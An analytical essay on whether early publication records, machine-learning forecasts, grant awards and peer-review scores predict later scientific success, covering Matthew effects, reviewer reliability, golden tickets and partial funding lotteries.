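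The headline of Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026) refers to large jumps, which were rare, but smaller rises were common. Nearly half of the researchers in the top tenth at mid-career had not been there earlier. Most of these newcomers came from the two groups just below, and about 16% of the mid-career top tenth came from lower groups.

The study's early stage isn't very early, which limits what a funder can take from it. Someone who has been publishing for up to fourteen years may already run a laboratory, and the mid-career stage begins the next year, with much of the same staff, equipment and unfinished work. Kwiek told Times Higher Education that papers help researchers win grants, which pay for people and equipment that help them win more grants. The persistence could therefore come from resources as well as ability.

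Second, the sample includes only scientists who stayed in research. About a third of scientists stop publishing within four years and about half within ten. Someone who started in the top tenth and left research after eighteen years isn't in the data, so the study overstates the share of early stars who are still in the top tenth late in their careers. If one early star had left research for every four who stayed, that share would be nearer 40% than 50%.

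Third, every author gets full credit for a paper, however many authors it has. A scientist who joins a large collaboration can rise quickly and stay near the top by remaining a member. This might be why physics had the highest share of scientists who stayed in the top tenth from mid-career to late career (60%) and the highest share who jumped from the bottom tenth to the top (2.2%). Kwiek warned against using the results to move people out of research, because publication indicators work "much worse at the individual level" than for large groups.

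### One hit or several

Kwiek and Szymula's measure depends on where papers appear, not on how often each is cited. In *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026) instead tested whether researchers in Ireland who write highly cited papers go on to write more. They sorted papers from 2022 to 2025 whose first or corresponding author worked in Ireland into about 330 subfields. A paper earned credit if it was among the most cited tenth of the Irish papers in its subfield and year. All its authors in Ireland received the same credit, up to one point per paper.

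A single success was a weak predictor of later success. Of the 1,999 researchers who scored exactly one point in 2022, most of those still active scored nothing in each of the next three years. Among the 110 who scored more than two and up to three points, the median for those still active was one point in each later year. For the 29 who scored more than four, the medians were 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Some of the best performers in 2022 had evidently been lucky that year, but as a group they kept some of their advantage.

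Repetition over several years was also informative. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin counted how many times each researcher had scored between 2022 and 2024, and then checked who scored again in 2025:

| Years with a score, 2022–2024 | Researchers | Scored in 2025, among those still active | Scored in 2025, among all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 8,996 | 36% | 19% |
| Two | 1,950 | 48% | 39% |
| Three | 430 | 66% | 60% |

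The last column follows from their counts and includes people who published nothing from an Irish institution in 2025. It is more useful to an Irish funder, who can't know in advance which researchers will leave the country or stop publishing. With these people included, those who had scored in all three years were about three times as likely to score again as those who had scored once.

However, the threshold for success was low. About 25% of all papers met it, because most papers belong to more than one subfield and need to do well in only one. If every paper had the same 25% chance, someone who wrote one paper a year would succeed in 25% of years, and someone who wrote four would succeed in 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). Differences in how many papers people write could therefore produce much of the pattern, even if nobody's papers were better than anyone else's. To separate the effects of quantity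 and quality, one would have to compare researchers who publish equally often.

### Steady output and rare breakthroughs

The studies in this section use measures of success that barely reflect a breakthrough. A new paper can raise its author's h-index by at most one, whether it has 10,000 citations or just enough to count. In Kwiek and Szymula's ranking, a paper that later earns its author a Nobel Prize counts for no more than any other paper in the same journal, and in the Irish scores it earns at most one point. The Transmitter gives Albert Einstein's h-index as 96, while the 100 cell biologists whom Penner and colleagues picked for their record in the journal *Cell* average 97.

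These measures are predictable partly because they limit what one paper can contribute. A total of many small contributions changes slowly, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. A breakthrough depends on one extreme result, so luck can't average out in the same way. Philip Ball objected similarly to the h-index formula in *Can scientists’ success be reduced to a formula, asks Philip Ball*. He accepted that many scientific careers may build influence steadily, but doubted that a small difference in a metric would distinguish careers as much as an unpredictable insight or a stroke of luck.

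Early output predicts later output much better than it predicts breakthroughs. Suppose scientists in the top tenth by output will write 90 more papers and everyone else 30, and each paper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a breakthrough. One funder picks 1,000 scientists from the top tenth by early output, and another picks 1,000 at random. By Kwiek and Szymula's figures, about 520 of the first group will be in the top tenth later, compared with 100 of the second. But the first group can expect only about 6 breakthroughs and the second between 3 and 4. The first group therefore has more than five times as many top producers but only about 1.7 times as many expected breakthroughs, and more than 99% of the scientists in either group never make one.

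The calculation assumes that a paper by a productive scientist is no more likely to be a breakthrough than a paper by anyone else. If it were twice as likely, the advantage would rise to about 2.4 to one.

### Machine-learning forecasts

Machine learning can use many more inputs than a five-term formula, including the text of the papers. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a public test of how well such systems forecast research. One of its tasks is to predict how many citations a new AI paper will receive in its first twelve months. The models learned from papers posted between October 2023 and September 2024 and made predictions for papers from the following year. For each author, the models used only information available on the day the paper came out.

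A model that saw only the title and abstract put papers in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual citations. Statistics about the authors and the papers they cited, such as h-index and past citations, gave 0.37 without the text. Combining these with the text, the references and the authors' earlier papers raised the correlation to 0.51. An AI agent that designed and tested its own methods reached 0.53. The agent's predictions were off by 4.3 citations on average, while the average paper received 5.8.

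The order changes under the ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to very highly cited papers. It was 0.36 for the statistics and 0.29 for the title and abstract. Past records may therefore be better at predicting which papers will be extreme successes than at ranking the rest. This could be because authors with strong records do better work or because more people read whatever they write. The best method reached a correlation of 0.44, which explains about 19% of the variance. These forecasts are for finished papers in one fast-moving field, so they can't show how well a model would choose people. A year is also too short to judge work like Karikó and Weissman's, which few people noticed at first.

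Models can be much more accurate when they predict a past decision. Gouveia and colleagues studied Brazil's multi-level national research productivity grants, using the CVs and citation records of computer scientists who held them. Given one random holder of the top level and one random holder of a lower level, their best model would score the top-level holder higher about 97% of the time. They tested it on researchers who were not in its training data. Publications, supervision of graduate students and management posts provided much of the predictive information, while patents and software added nothing detectable.

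Gouveia and colleagues suggest that Brazil could largely automate these awards. But the committees had access to much the same CVs, so the model shows only that their decisions follow a pattern. It doesn't show that they chose the people who went on to do the best work, and a model that learns to copy a committee will also copy its mistakes. To test whether a model can predict discoveries, researchers would need to give it only the information available on the day of the award, then compare its choices with what the scientists discovered afterwards.

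### AI-assisted writing

AI is also making papers easier to produce, so a publication record is weaker evidence of what its author can do. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic imagines a single graduate student in theoretical computer science proving hundreds or thousands of theorems with AI during a PhD, and concludes that each theorem should no longer be its own paper. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty had urged hiring committees to consider, besides a candidate's earlier works, at most three from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Such a limit would remove most of the reward for volume, but it would also leave committees with too few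 recent papers to average out luck. Past figures may be a poor guide to how well the remaining signals work now, because everyone in Kwiek and Szymula's study began publishing in the 1990s or earlier, when writing many papers took a great deal of a scientist's own time.

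## How early awards create the success they predict

A publication record partly reflects the support its author received. If an early award brought much of that support, the author's later success doesn't prove that the funder chose well. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a foundation that supports leading biomedical scientists in the United States, is an example. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) reported in *Matthew* that HHMI's investigators at the time included 16 Nobel laureates and 152 members of the National Academy of Sciences. This may be because HHMI is good at finding talent, or because its money and prestige help people do work that wins prizes.

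### Separating foresight from help

Suppose a committee chooses between two equally able applicants. The winner hires staff, buys equipment and lists the award on their CV, which makes it easier to attract good students and collaborators. The winner then publishes more, or at least more people notice what they publish. The next committee sees a stronger record as well as the first award, and chooses the same person again. The loser may by now have stopped applying. Ten years later, the first committee sees that the winner has done far better and concludes that it chose well. The 2025 review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* says that this loop can exaggerate differences between researchers, but also that some repeated success should be expected because those differences are real.

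We can write the two explanations as a sum. Let Y₁ be what someone achieves with the award, and Y₀ what the same person would have achieved without it. The average gap between winners and losers is then

E[Y₁ | won] − E[Y₀ | lost] = (E[Y₁ | won] − E[Y₀ | won]) + (E[Y₀ | won] − E[Y₀ | lost]).

The gap between winners' and losers' later results has two parts. Help is how much the award changed the winners' results, and foresight is how much better the winners would have done than the losers anyway. Suppose winners go on to write 12 papers on average and losers write eight. These figures could come from a funder that chose winners at random and whose grants added four papers each, or from one that picked people who would have written 12 papers anyway and whose grants added nothing. A funder that follows only its winners knows even less, because it doesn't see the losers' average.

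Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off helps to separate the award's help from the reviewers' foresight. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. These applicants have nearly the same scores, so they should have had similar prospects, and any later gap between winners and losers is mostly due to the award. Subtracting the award's effect from the gap between all winners and all losers gives a rough estimate of foresight, provided the award helps strong applicants about as much as borderline ones.

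### Dutch grants and the applicants who stop applying

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this method to study a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. Committees score the applicants and fund everyone above a cut-off. The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
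|---|---:|---:|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the first grant received about €180,000 more from four large Dutch and European grant programmes than those who narrowly missed it, not counting the first grant itself. There was no such jump between neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the ranking, so a steady rise in ability from rank to rank is unlikely to explain the difference.

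Part of the gap arose because losers applied for mid-career grants less often than winners. Those who did apply also succeeded less often (10/40 = 25%, against 26/59 ≈ 44%). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, closing about 30% of the gap. If the additional applications had succeeded at the winners' rate of 44%, they would have closed about half. Both figures assume that the losers who didn't apply would have done as well as others who did. Bol and colleagues found that the difference in applications did not come from losers leaving academia or the country. They suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost a funder almost nothing.

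The grant didn't appear to improve the winners' work. Publications, citations and h-index all rose with an applicant's rank, but none jumped at the cut-off, either before or after the competition. The winners' later success therefore doesn't seem to have come from a better publication record. The first award may have impressed reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

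Other studies also find little effect on output. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council with 406 applicants who reached the final stage and lost. They had no cut-off to use, so they weighted the two groups to match on age, past publications and other characteristics. The winners later received more research income but overall did not publish more papers or receive more citations, even though the study left out 45 losers who had won a similar award elsewhere. These were probably some of the strongest losers, so leaving them out should have made the winners look better. Among women, the winners were cited more than the losers, but the estimates for men are too imprecise to establish that the award helped women more.

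Stavropoulou and Viney also cite an earlier study by Jacob and Lefgren, which found that an NIH grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional paper over five years. A 2014 study of young Russian medical researchers, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, found that the grants had no effect on papers or citations. When its author pooled the results with those of similar studies from four other countries, he found a small effect, which he attributed to the natural growth in output of people who were already productive.

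### A replication across six funders

The Dutch result may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who won early-career funding, 26% later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who had lost. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. Traag and colleagues estimated that the award itself accounted for about three points of the 11-point gap, roughly a quarter, and attributed the rest to differences between the applicants. The true effect near the cut-off has about a 9% probability of being zero or negative.

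Here too, losers were less likely to reapply. In a statistical model that also covered applicants far from the cut-off, someone of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years if they had won and 29% if they had lost. A previous win did not raise reviewers' scores. This suggests that most of the Matthew effect in these programmes came from applicants' decisions rather than from reviewers favouring past winners.

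The study has two weaknesses. Most of the programmes had no strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate one from the review scores. They also couldn't follow applicants from one funder to another, so a rejected applicant who won a grant elsewhere looks like someone who gave up. In the Netherlands, the programme that Bol and colleagues studied is the main source of funding for young scientists, which may be why rejection there did more damage.

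A simulation offers weak support for the idea that dropout matters. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), AI agents act as researchers competing for grants, and every applicant near the cut-off applies again. Narrow winners received no detectable increase in later funding. But the estimate was imprecise, and simulated researchers may not react to rejection as people do.

### Narrow losers who did better

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found evidence against the idea that early success breeds success. Among young scientists who applied for an R01, the NIH's main grant for independent researchers, those who narrowly lost later did better than those who narrowly won. The study covered applications from 1990 to 2005 by people who had first applied to the NIH no more than three years earlier. Of these applicants, 561 narrowly won and 623 narrowly lost. The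 two groups did not differ clearly beforehand on any of ten characteristics, including past publications and citations. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

Over the next five years, 16.1% of the narrow losers' papers were among the top 5% by citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. A similar gap remained in the following five years. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person, even though the losers had received less NIH money at first.

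However, these figures include only people who later applied for or received NIH grants. Wang and colleagues estimated that narrowly missing a grant raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by about 13 percentage points. Suppose all of 100 winners stay but only 87 of 100 losers do, and that everyone who stays writes ten papers while those who leave write none. The winners would then produce 133 highly cited papers and the losers 140, so the losers' lead would be about 5% for the whole group, compared with 21% per remaining scientist.

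If the two groups had equal prospects, the loss of weaker researchers would not fully explain why the remaining losers did better. Even if none of the 13% who left would ever have written a highly cited paper, their departure would raise the losers' share of highly cited papers from 13.3% to only 15.3% (13.3/0.87), below the 16.1% of those who remained.

Wang and colleagues made a similar check with the real data, equalizing the two groups' dropout rates by removing winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones. The losers still did better. They concluded that dropout explains only part of the difference and that failure may have strengthened those who persisted. Changes in topic, collaborators or institution did not explain the rest. The main cut-off estimates were only just statistically significant, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.046.

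This check works only if everyone who carried on after losing would also have carried on after winning. Traag and colleagues used a simulation to show how it can fail otherwise. In a simplified version, 100 winners and 100 losers do equally good work. Twenty winners apply again regardless of how their work is going, but only the ten best losers apply again. After the ten weakest of those winners are removed, the rest average around the 74th percentile and the ten losers around the 95th, so the losers look much better even though losing didn't improve anyone's work.

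The replication fits this explanation. Among applicants near the cut-off who applied again, those who lost the first time had been cited more in the meantime. Among all applicants near the cut-off, including those who never applied again, winners and losers had about the same citation impact. Traag and colleagues found no such advantage for losers at any funder over ten years, the period Wang and colleagues studied. One reviewer, whose comments eLife published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, thought that even the five-year result came from just one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

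A committee therefore has little reason to treat an early rejection as a good sign. It also has little reason to hold a narrow loss against someone who has kept going, because neither study found that such people later did worse work.

### Prestige without the money

An award changes both what scientists can do and how others see them. To measure only the second effect, Azoulay and colleagues looked at citations to papers that HHMI investigators had published before their appointment. An appointment can't improve a paper already in print, so any additional citations must come from the attention the appointment attracts.

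The researchers started with 424 investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1984 and 2003. They tried to match each paper an investigator had published before the appointment with a similar paper by a scientist who had won a respected early-career prize but not an HHMI appointment. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, list the scientist in the same position among those authors, and have a similar citation history up to the appointment. This produced 3,636 pairs.

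After the appointment, citations to the investigators' papers rose 12% above the expected level, according to MIT News. The increase was short-lived and largest for papers published shortly before it. It was also larger for papers in less prominent journals or new research areas, and for scientists who had been less well known. Prestige seems to matter most when readers have little else to judge a paper by, which is often true of unusual work. The estimated effect was much larger when Azoulay and colleagues didn't match individual papers, because it then partly reflected differences between the papers.

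The sociologist Robert Merton called the underlying problem the "41st chair". The French Academy has only 40 seats, so it has always excluded people who were as good as some of its members. The HHMI study compares people who were selected with people who were not, but both groups had already done very well. A first award to an unknown researcher could have a larger effect. The study also found close matches for fewer than half of the investigators' earlier papers, so the result may not apply to the most unusual papers.

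### Early work with a top scientist

Collaborators may also give researchers an advantage. Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists*, studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They checked whether each researcher had, in the first three years of their career, published with a top scientist, defined as someone in the most cited 5% of the field.

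Among researchers who were not in the top tenth by early publications, early citations or the prestige of their institutions, 27.2% of those with a top co-author became top scientists by the 20th year of their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without one. For researchers who were in the top tenth on all three, a top co-author made no clear difference, and more than 75% became top scientists either way.

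Li and colleagues then compared pairs of researchers who had few early citations and similar early records, except that only one in each pair had a top co-author. Depending on the field, the researchers with top co-authors received 15% to 38% more citations on average for papers they published from the fourth to the 20th year of their careers. They were also more likely to work with other top scientists later. But in cell biology and neuroscience, the researcher with the top co-author had more citations per paper in only about 48% of pairs. The advantage in those fields therefore came mostly from publishing more papers, or from a few very successful people who raised the average.

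Li and colleagues acknowledge that top scientists may simply attract the best students. Three years of publications are weak evidence of a researcher's ability, so two people with the same early record may differ in ways that a supervisor can see. The study also includes only people who published for at least 20 years, so it can't show whether an early top co-author helps someone stay in research. A programme could test whether the collaboration itself helps by holding a lottery among equally qualified students for places in leading laboratories.

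### More hits and more failures at HHMI

The studies of ordinary grants found little effect on output, but HHMI offers a different kind of support. Its appointments last five years, and it usually renews them at least once. It gives scientists large budgets and lets them change direction. NIH grants generally pay for a project the applicant described in advance, and scientists who want to renew them need results sooner.

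Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of an HHMI appointment, then gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the investigators. They measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments. Measuring changes removes fixed differences between the groups, such as differences in ability that affect output equally before and after.

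An appointment raised the number of papers investigators published by about 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by about 96%. They also published about 35% more failures. A paper counted as a failure if, after adjusting for age, it was cited less than the least cited paper the same scientist had published before the appointment. Failures therefore remained a similar share of all papers, while the share in the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96/1.39).

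Failures did not become a smaller share of HHMI investigators' papers, which suggests that the investigators took more risks. If HHMI had merely picked people whose work was about to improve, we would expect that share to fall. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers need time to experiment and must believe that nobody will punish them for short-term failure. Prestige alone also seems unable to explain the near doubling of top papers, since citations to older papers rose only 12%, and only briefly.

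Selection may still explain part of the result. The committee consists almost entirely of members of the National Academy of Sciences, who may notice a promising line of work before it shows up in publications or citations. Matching scientists on past records can't control for this foresight. And because HHMI provides freedom, time, money and prestige together, the comparison can't show which of them matters. A funder could find out more by giving equal budgets to similar scientists and randomly assigning some to short, fixed projects and others to long, flexible support.

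### Whether advantages accumulate

The advantage from an early award need not keep growing. If it did, early awards could create an elite from equally able people. In a simple model, researchers enter a series of competitions, and their chance of winning each depends only on whether they won the one before. Using the Dutch figures, that chance is 26% after a win and 10% after a loss. The winner of the first competition is 16 percentage points more likely than a loser to win the second, but only 2.6 points more likely to win the third (0.16² ≈ 0.026) and 0.4 points more likely to win the fourth. With the figures from the six funders, the advantage shrinks from two points in the second competition to 0.04 points in the third.

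The advantage of a lucky start lasts longer if committees count every past award or if the start leads to a permanent job. The nine-point difference in professorships suggests that the Dutch grants had a lasting effect on some careers. Awards can therefore strongly influence who holds senior posts even if they have little effect on the quality of anyone's work.

The evidence suggests that most awards add modestly to existing differences in publications and citations. Winning made little difference to output near the cut-offs, and most of the gap in later funding across the six funders came from differences between applicants. The main exception is HHMI, whose support is much longer and more flexible than an ordinary grant. The cut-off studies are all too small to show whether awards lead to more breakthroughs. If one in 100 applicants made a breakthrough, the NIH study would include about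 six of them in each group, and even if the award doubled that number, the effect could easily go undetected.

Differences between first-time grant applicants also reflect more than talent, because family income, schooling and the choice of PhD supervisor have already affected their records. Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off can't measure these earlier advantages, because both groups are about equally likely to have had them.

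## What expert reviewers can tell, and the case for lotteries

Applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off later produce similar work, so small differences between their scores can't mean much. Reviewers may still be able to tell an excellent proposal from an ordinary one, or an ordinary one from a bad one. The better they do this, the more a funder would lose by drawing lots instead.

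### How a panel ranks proposals

At the NIH, up to three reviewers read each application and score it before the panel meets. The panel drops 40 to 50% of applications without discussing them. It then debates the rest, and every member submits a final score anonymously. The NIH averages these scores and compares the average with those of the panel's other applications to get a percentile, where 0 is best. Its institutes then fund applications roughly in order until the money runs out.

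This procedure discards information at several steps. Reviewers must reduce their views on significance, method and originality to a single number, and each does so differently. The average hides whether the whole panel was lukewarm or half of it was enthusiastic. With a cut-off, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a proposal gets a full grant or nothing.

### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the quality of the applications, or on how to translate a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The NIH had funded all 25 applications, so this is a clear case of range restriction, though some writers have since cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

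As with estimates of Q, averaging more judgements makes a score more reliable. If n reviewers score each proposal, the reliability of their average is

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance in the quality of proposals and σ² is the variance of one reviewer's error. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every standard, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three.

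Suppose the same reviewers see only the best fifth of these proposals. If quality follows a bell curve, its variance within that fifth is 22% of its variance in the whole pool. Reliability then falls to 0.10 for one reviewer and 0.25 for three, although the reviewers are no worse at their job. Pier and colleagues estimated a reliability of zero for one reviewer, but their uncertainty range extended to 0.14, so a true value of 0.10 would fit their data.

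Reviewers therefore agree moderately well about applications in general and very little about the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. A funder that supports one application in ten has to choose among the top-scoring ones.

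More reviewers would make scores more reliable, but a funder would need many of them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, calculate from earlier studies that it would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". They also analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, where the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application, and only 3.1% came from reviewers who were consistently harsh or generous, so correcting for harshness would barely help.

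Discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it doesn't make separate panels more likely to agree with each other. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05.

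Many funding decisions therefore depend on who happens to review the application. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an analysis of 2,705 Australian applications, 620 of which won funding. In simulations with different draws of reviewers, 59% of the winners sometimes lost, and only 9% of all applications won every time.

### How well scores predict results

Researchers check whether reviewers' scores are accurate by comparing them with later results. The level of agreement among reviewers doesn't show whether they are right, because they may agree out of a shared prejudice or disagree because each has noticed something important.

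In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published such a comparison for 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They adjusted for field, year, and the applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 7.3% fewer publications, 14.8% fewer citations, and 22.1% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not reveal, and their scores were most informative about exceptional papers.

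Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained only 0.78% of the variance in citations. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Grants with scores of 2 or better stood out from the rest, but even among the 1,987 with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

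The two findings are compatible, because Li and Agha emphasised the average difference in citations between grants with different scores, while Fang and colleagues emphasised the variation among grants with the same score. In Fang and colleagues' sample, a score one percentile point better went with 9.6 more citations on average, so a score ten points better went with about 96 more. That is a large difference compared with the average of 291 citations per grant in the full dataset. But a grant's citation count typically differed by about 600 from the average for its score. Scores can therefore help a funder choose among thousands of applications, even though they are nearly useless for choosing between two.

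Range restriction explains some of the remaining contrast. Leaving out scores worse than 20 cuts the standard deviation of the scores from about 10 points to less than 6. If the slope and scatter stayed the same, scores would explain about 2.6% of the variance among all the funded grants, compared with 0.8% in the restricted group. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can recognise the top 2% and the weak applications but cannot rank those between 2% and 20%. It adds that the Matthew effect could explain why the top 2% do so well.

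Neither analysis shows how the rejected applications would have turned out. Wang describes a rare case in which the US government's economic stimulus let one NIH institute fund 165 grants it would normally have rejected. These grants had about the same citation impact per million dollars as 458 grants above the usual funding cutoff, although the comparison was too imprecise to prove that the two groups were equal.

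Wang's own study avoids the problem by following papers, which can attract citations even after a conference rejects them. It covers 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had more places. Choosing those with the highest average reviewer scores led to more citations than drawing lots, so the scores contained useful information even among rejected papers. But the hypothetical lottery included even the weakest papers, whereas most real funding lotteries exclude weak proposals first. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, which is easier than judging plans.

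### Ideas that divide a panel

Averaging reviewers' scores can work against unusual proposals even when no reviewer dislikes novelty. Suppose three reviewers give a safe proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and a bold one 10, 6 and 4. The safe proposal wins with an average of 7 to 6.7, although only the bold one has a reviewer who thinks it is outstanding. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that this is one reason funding agencies seem conservative.

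Reviewers also seem to penalize novelty directly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 medical faculty members evaluate 150 research proposals, with reviewers assigned at random. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average, a modest penalty but enough to push a borderline proposal below the funding cutoff.

Some funders try to correct for this with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer overrule the rest of the panel. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used the idea since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. Wang tested the reasoning behind it on rejected papers that one reviewer had liked far more than the others did. These papers did about as well as papers drawn by lot. When the number of extra places was 10% of the number of papers accepted, they ranked 7.75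 percentile points lower in citations than the papers with the next-best average scores.

This is good evidence that a lone enthusiast is usually no better informed than the rest of the panel. It is weaker evidence against golden tickets as a way to find breakthroughs, because an extreme success scores only slightly higher than an ordinary one on citation percentiles, as it does on the h-index.

### Irish awardees and highly cited papers

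Panels' choices can also be compared with a simple count of highly cited papers. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin applied their scores for Irish researchers to 352 people who won Frontiers for the Future awards from Research Ireland between 2020 and 2025, and to 110 who won ERC grants. The ERC gives Starting, Consolidator and Advanced grants to researchers at successive career stages. As before, a score of one means roughly one paper that year in the most cited tenth of its subfield in Ireland.

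| Awardees | Share of active researchers who scored, by year (2022–2025) | Median score, by year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frontiers for the Future | 32–36% | 0 |
| ERC Starting, science and engineering | 33–50% | 0–0.17 |
| ERC Consolidator, science and engineering | 43–50% | 0–0.10 |
| ERC Advanced, all subjects | 27–56% | 0–0.75 |

The median Frontiers awardee had no such paper in any of the four years, despite the low threshold. In 2025, 36% of active Frontiers awardees scored, the same share as among researchers who had scored in only one of the previous three years.

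Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that panels and citations pick out substantially different people, which could mean that the panels overlook researchers who influence their fields. They therefore recommend using citation data to screen applicants before a panel reads their proposals.

The panels may instead value things that citations don't measure. The Frontiers programme's ten objectives include supporting women researchers and building up research at newer technological universities. The ERC looks for frontier research, which Sajindra and Ó Colgáin compare to opening a gate into a new pasture without knowing whether the herd will go through. Their example is Gregory Horndeski, who published a theory of gravity in 1974 and then left the field. Other physicists rediscovered the theory independently in 2011. But Sajindra and Ó Colgáin doubt that late recognition can explain their results,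 because only about 0.01% of papers go unnoticed for years and then become influential.

The data don't show which reading is right. Researchers chosen for their highly cited papers will tend to do well on a measure of highly cited papers. It would be fairer to compare awardees with the applicants the same panels rejected. The study also gives no base rate for all Irish researchers, so 36% could be well above average. It leaves out awardees' work in teams led from abroad, and papers from 2025 had had less than two years to collect citations.

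The median is the wrong statistic for breakthroughs. If one awardee in 100 makes a breakthrough, the median awardee won't make one, whether the panel chose well or at random. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin prefer the median because any large programme will have a few outstanding successes to advertise. That is a good reason to distrust anecdotes, but a funder can instead compare how often awardees and similar rejected applicants have extreme successes.

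### Choosing people by conversation

The physicist Donald Braben tried to find original thinkers without scores or panels. In the 1980s he ran Venture Research, a programme funded by the oil company BP. Applicants sent a short description of their idea instead of a full proposal, and Braben and his small staff talked at length with the most promising ones. They wanted to know whether the work could change how people think about an important subject, and whether the applicant was determined to do it. The researchers they chose received several years of support and could change direction during that time.

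Thousands of people approached the programme, and it backed about two dozen individuals and groups. By Braben's own count, roughly half of them made transformative discoveries. That would be a remarkably high success rate for such a rare outcome, but Braben chose the researchers himself and judged their success after he could see which results had become important. Nobody applied the same standard to the people he turned away. Labels like "transformative" can also be applied more or less strictly, as the panel ratings of completed ERC projects showed, so a slightly generous standard could account for much of his success rate.

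Some of the researchers were also easy to identify as exceptional beforehand. One of them, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, had won the Turing Award in 1972. Braben also gave the researchers he selected freedom, so, as with the Howard Hughes comparison, it is unclear how much of their success was due to selection and how much to freedom.

A conversation can still reveal things that a written proposal hides, such as how someone responds to an unexpected objection. But it can favour people who are charming or resemble the interviewer. The best outside evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves after reading reviews. According to Wang, they tended to choose proposals that had divided reviewers, without significantly reducing short-term performance. To test Braben's method properly, a funder could record its interviewers'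 choices, fund some of the people they rejected, and later have judges compare the results without knowing who had been chosen.

### How a partial lottery works

If reviewers can recognise the best and worst proposals but can't rank those in between, a partial lottery uses their judgement only where it is informative. The panel rejects weak proposals, funds the clearly outstanding ones, and draws lots among the rest. Some versions enter every acceptable proposal in the draw, including the best.

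Li and Agha's results can be used to estimate roughly how many citations a funder would lose by awarding some grants by lottery. Suppose a funder can support 15% of applications. Instead of funding the top 15%, it funds the top 10% and randomly picks half of the applications between the 10th and 20th percentiles. The lottery winners will then average the 15th percentile, compared with 12.5 for the applications they replace. When Li and Agha adjusted only for field and year, a score ten percentile points worse was associated with about 20% fewer citations, so a difference of 2.5 points would mean about 5% fewer. Since the lottery decides only a third of the grants, the whole programme would lose less than 2% of its citations.

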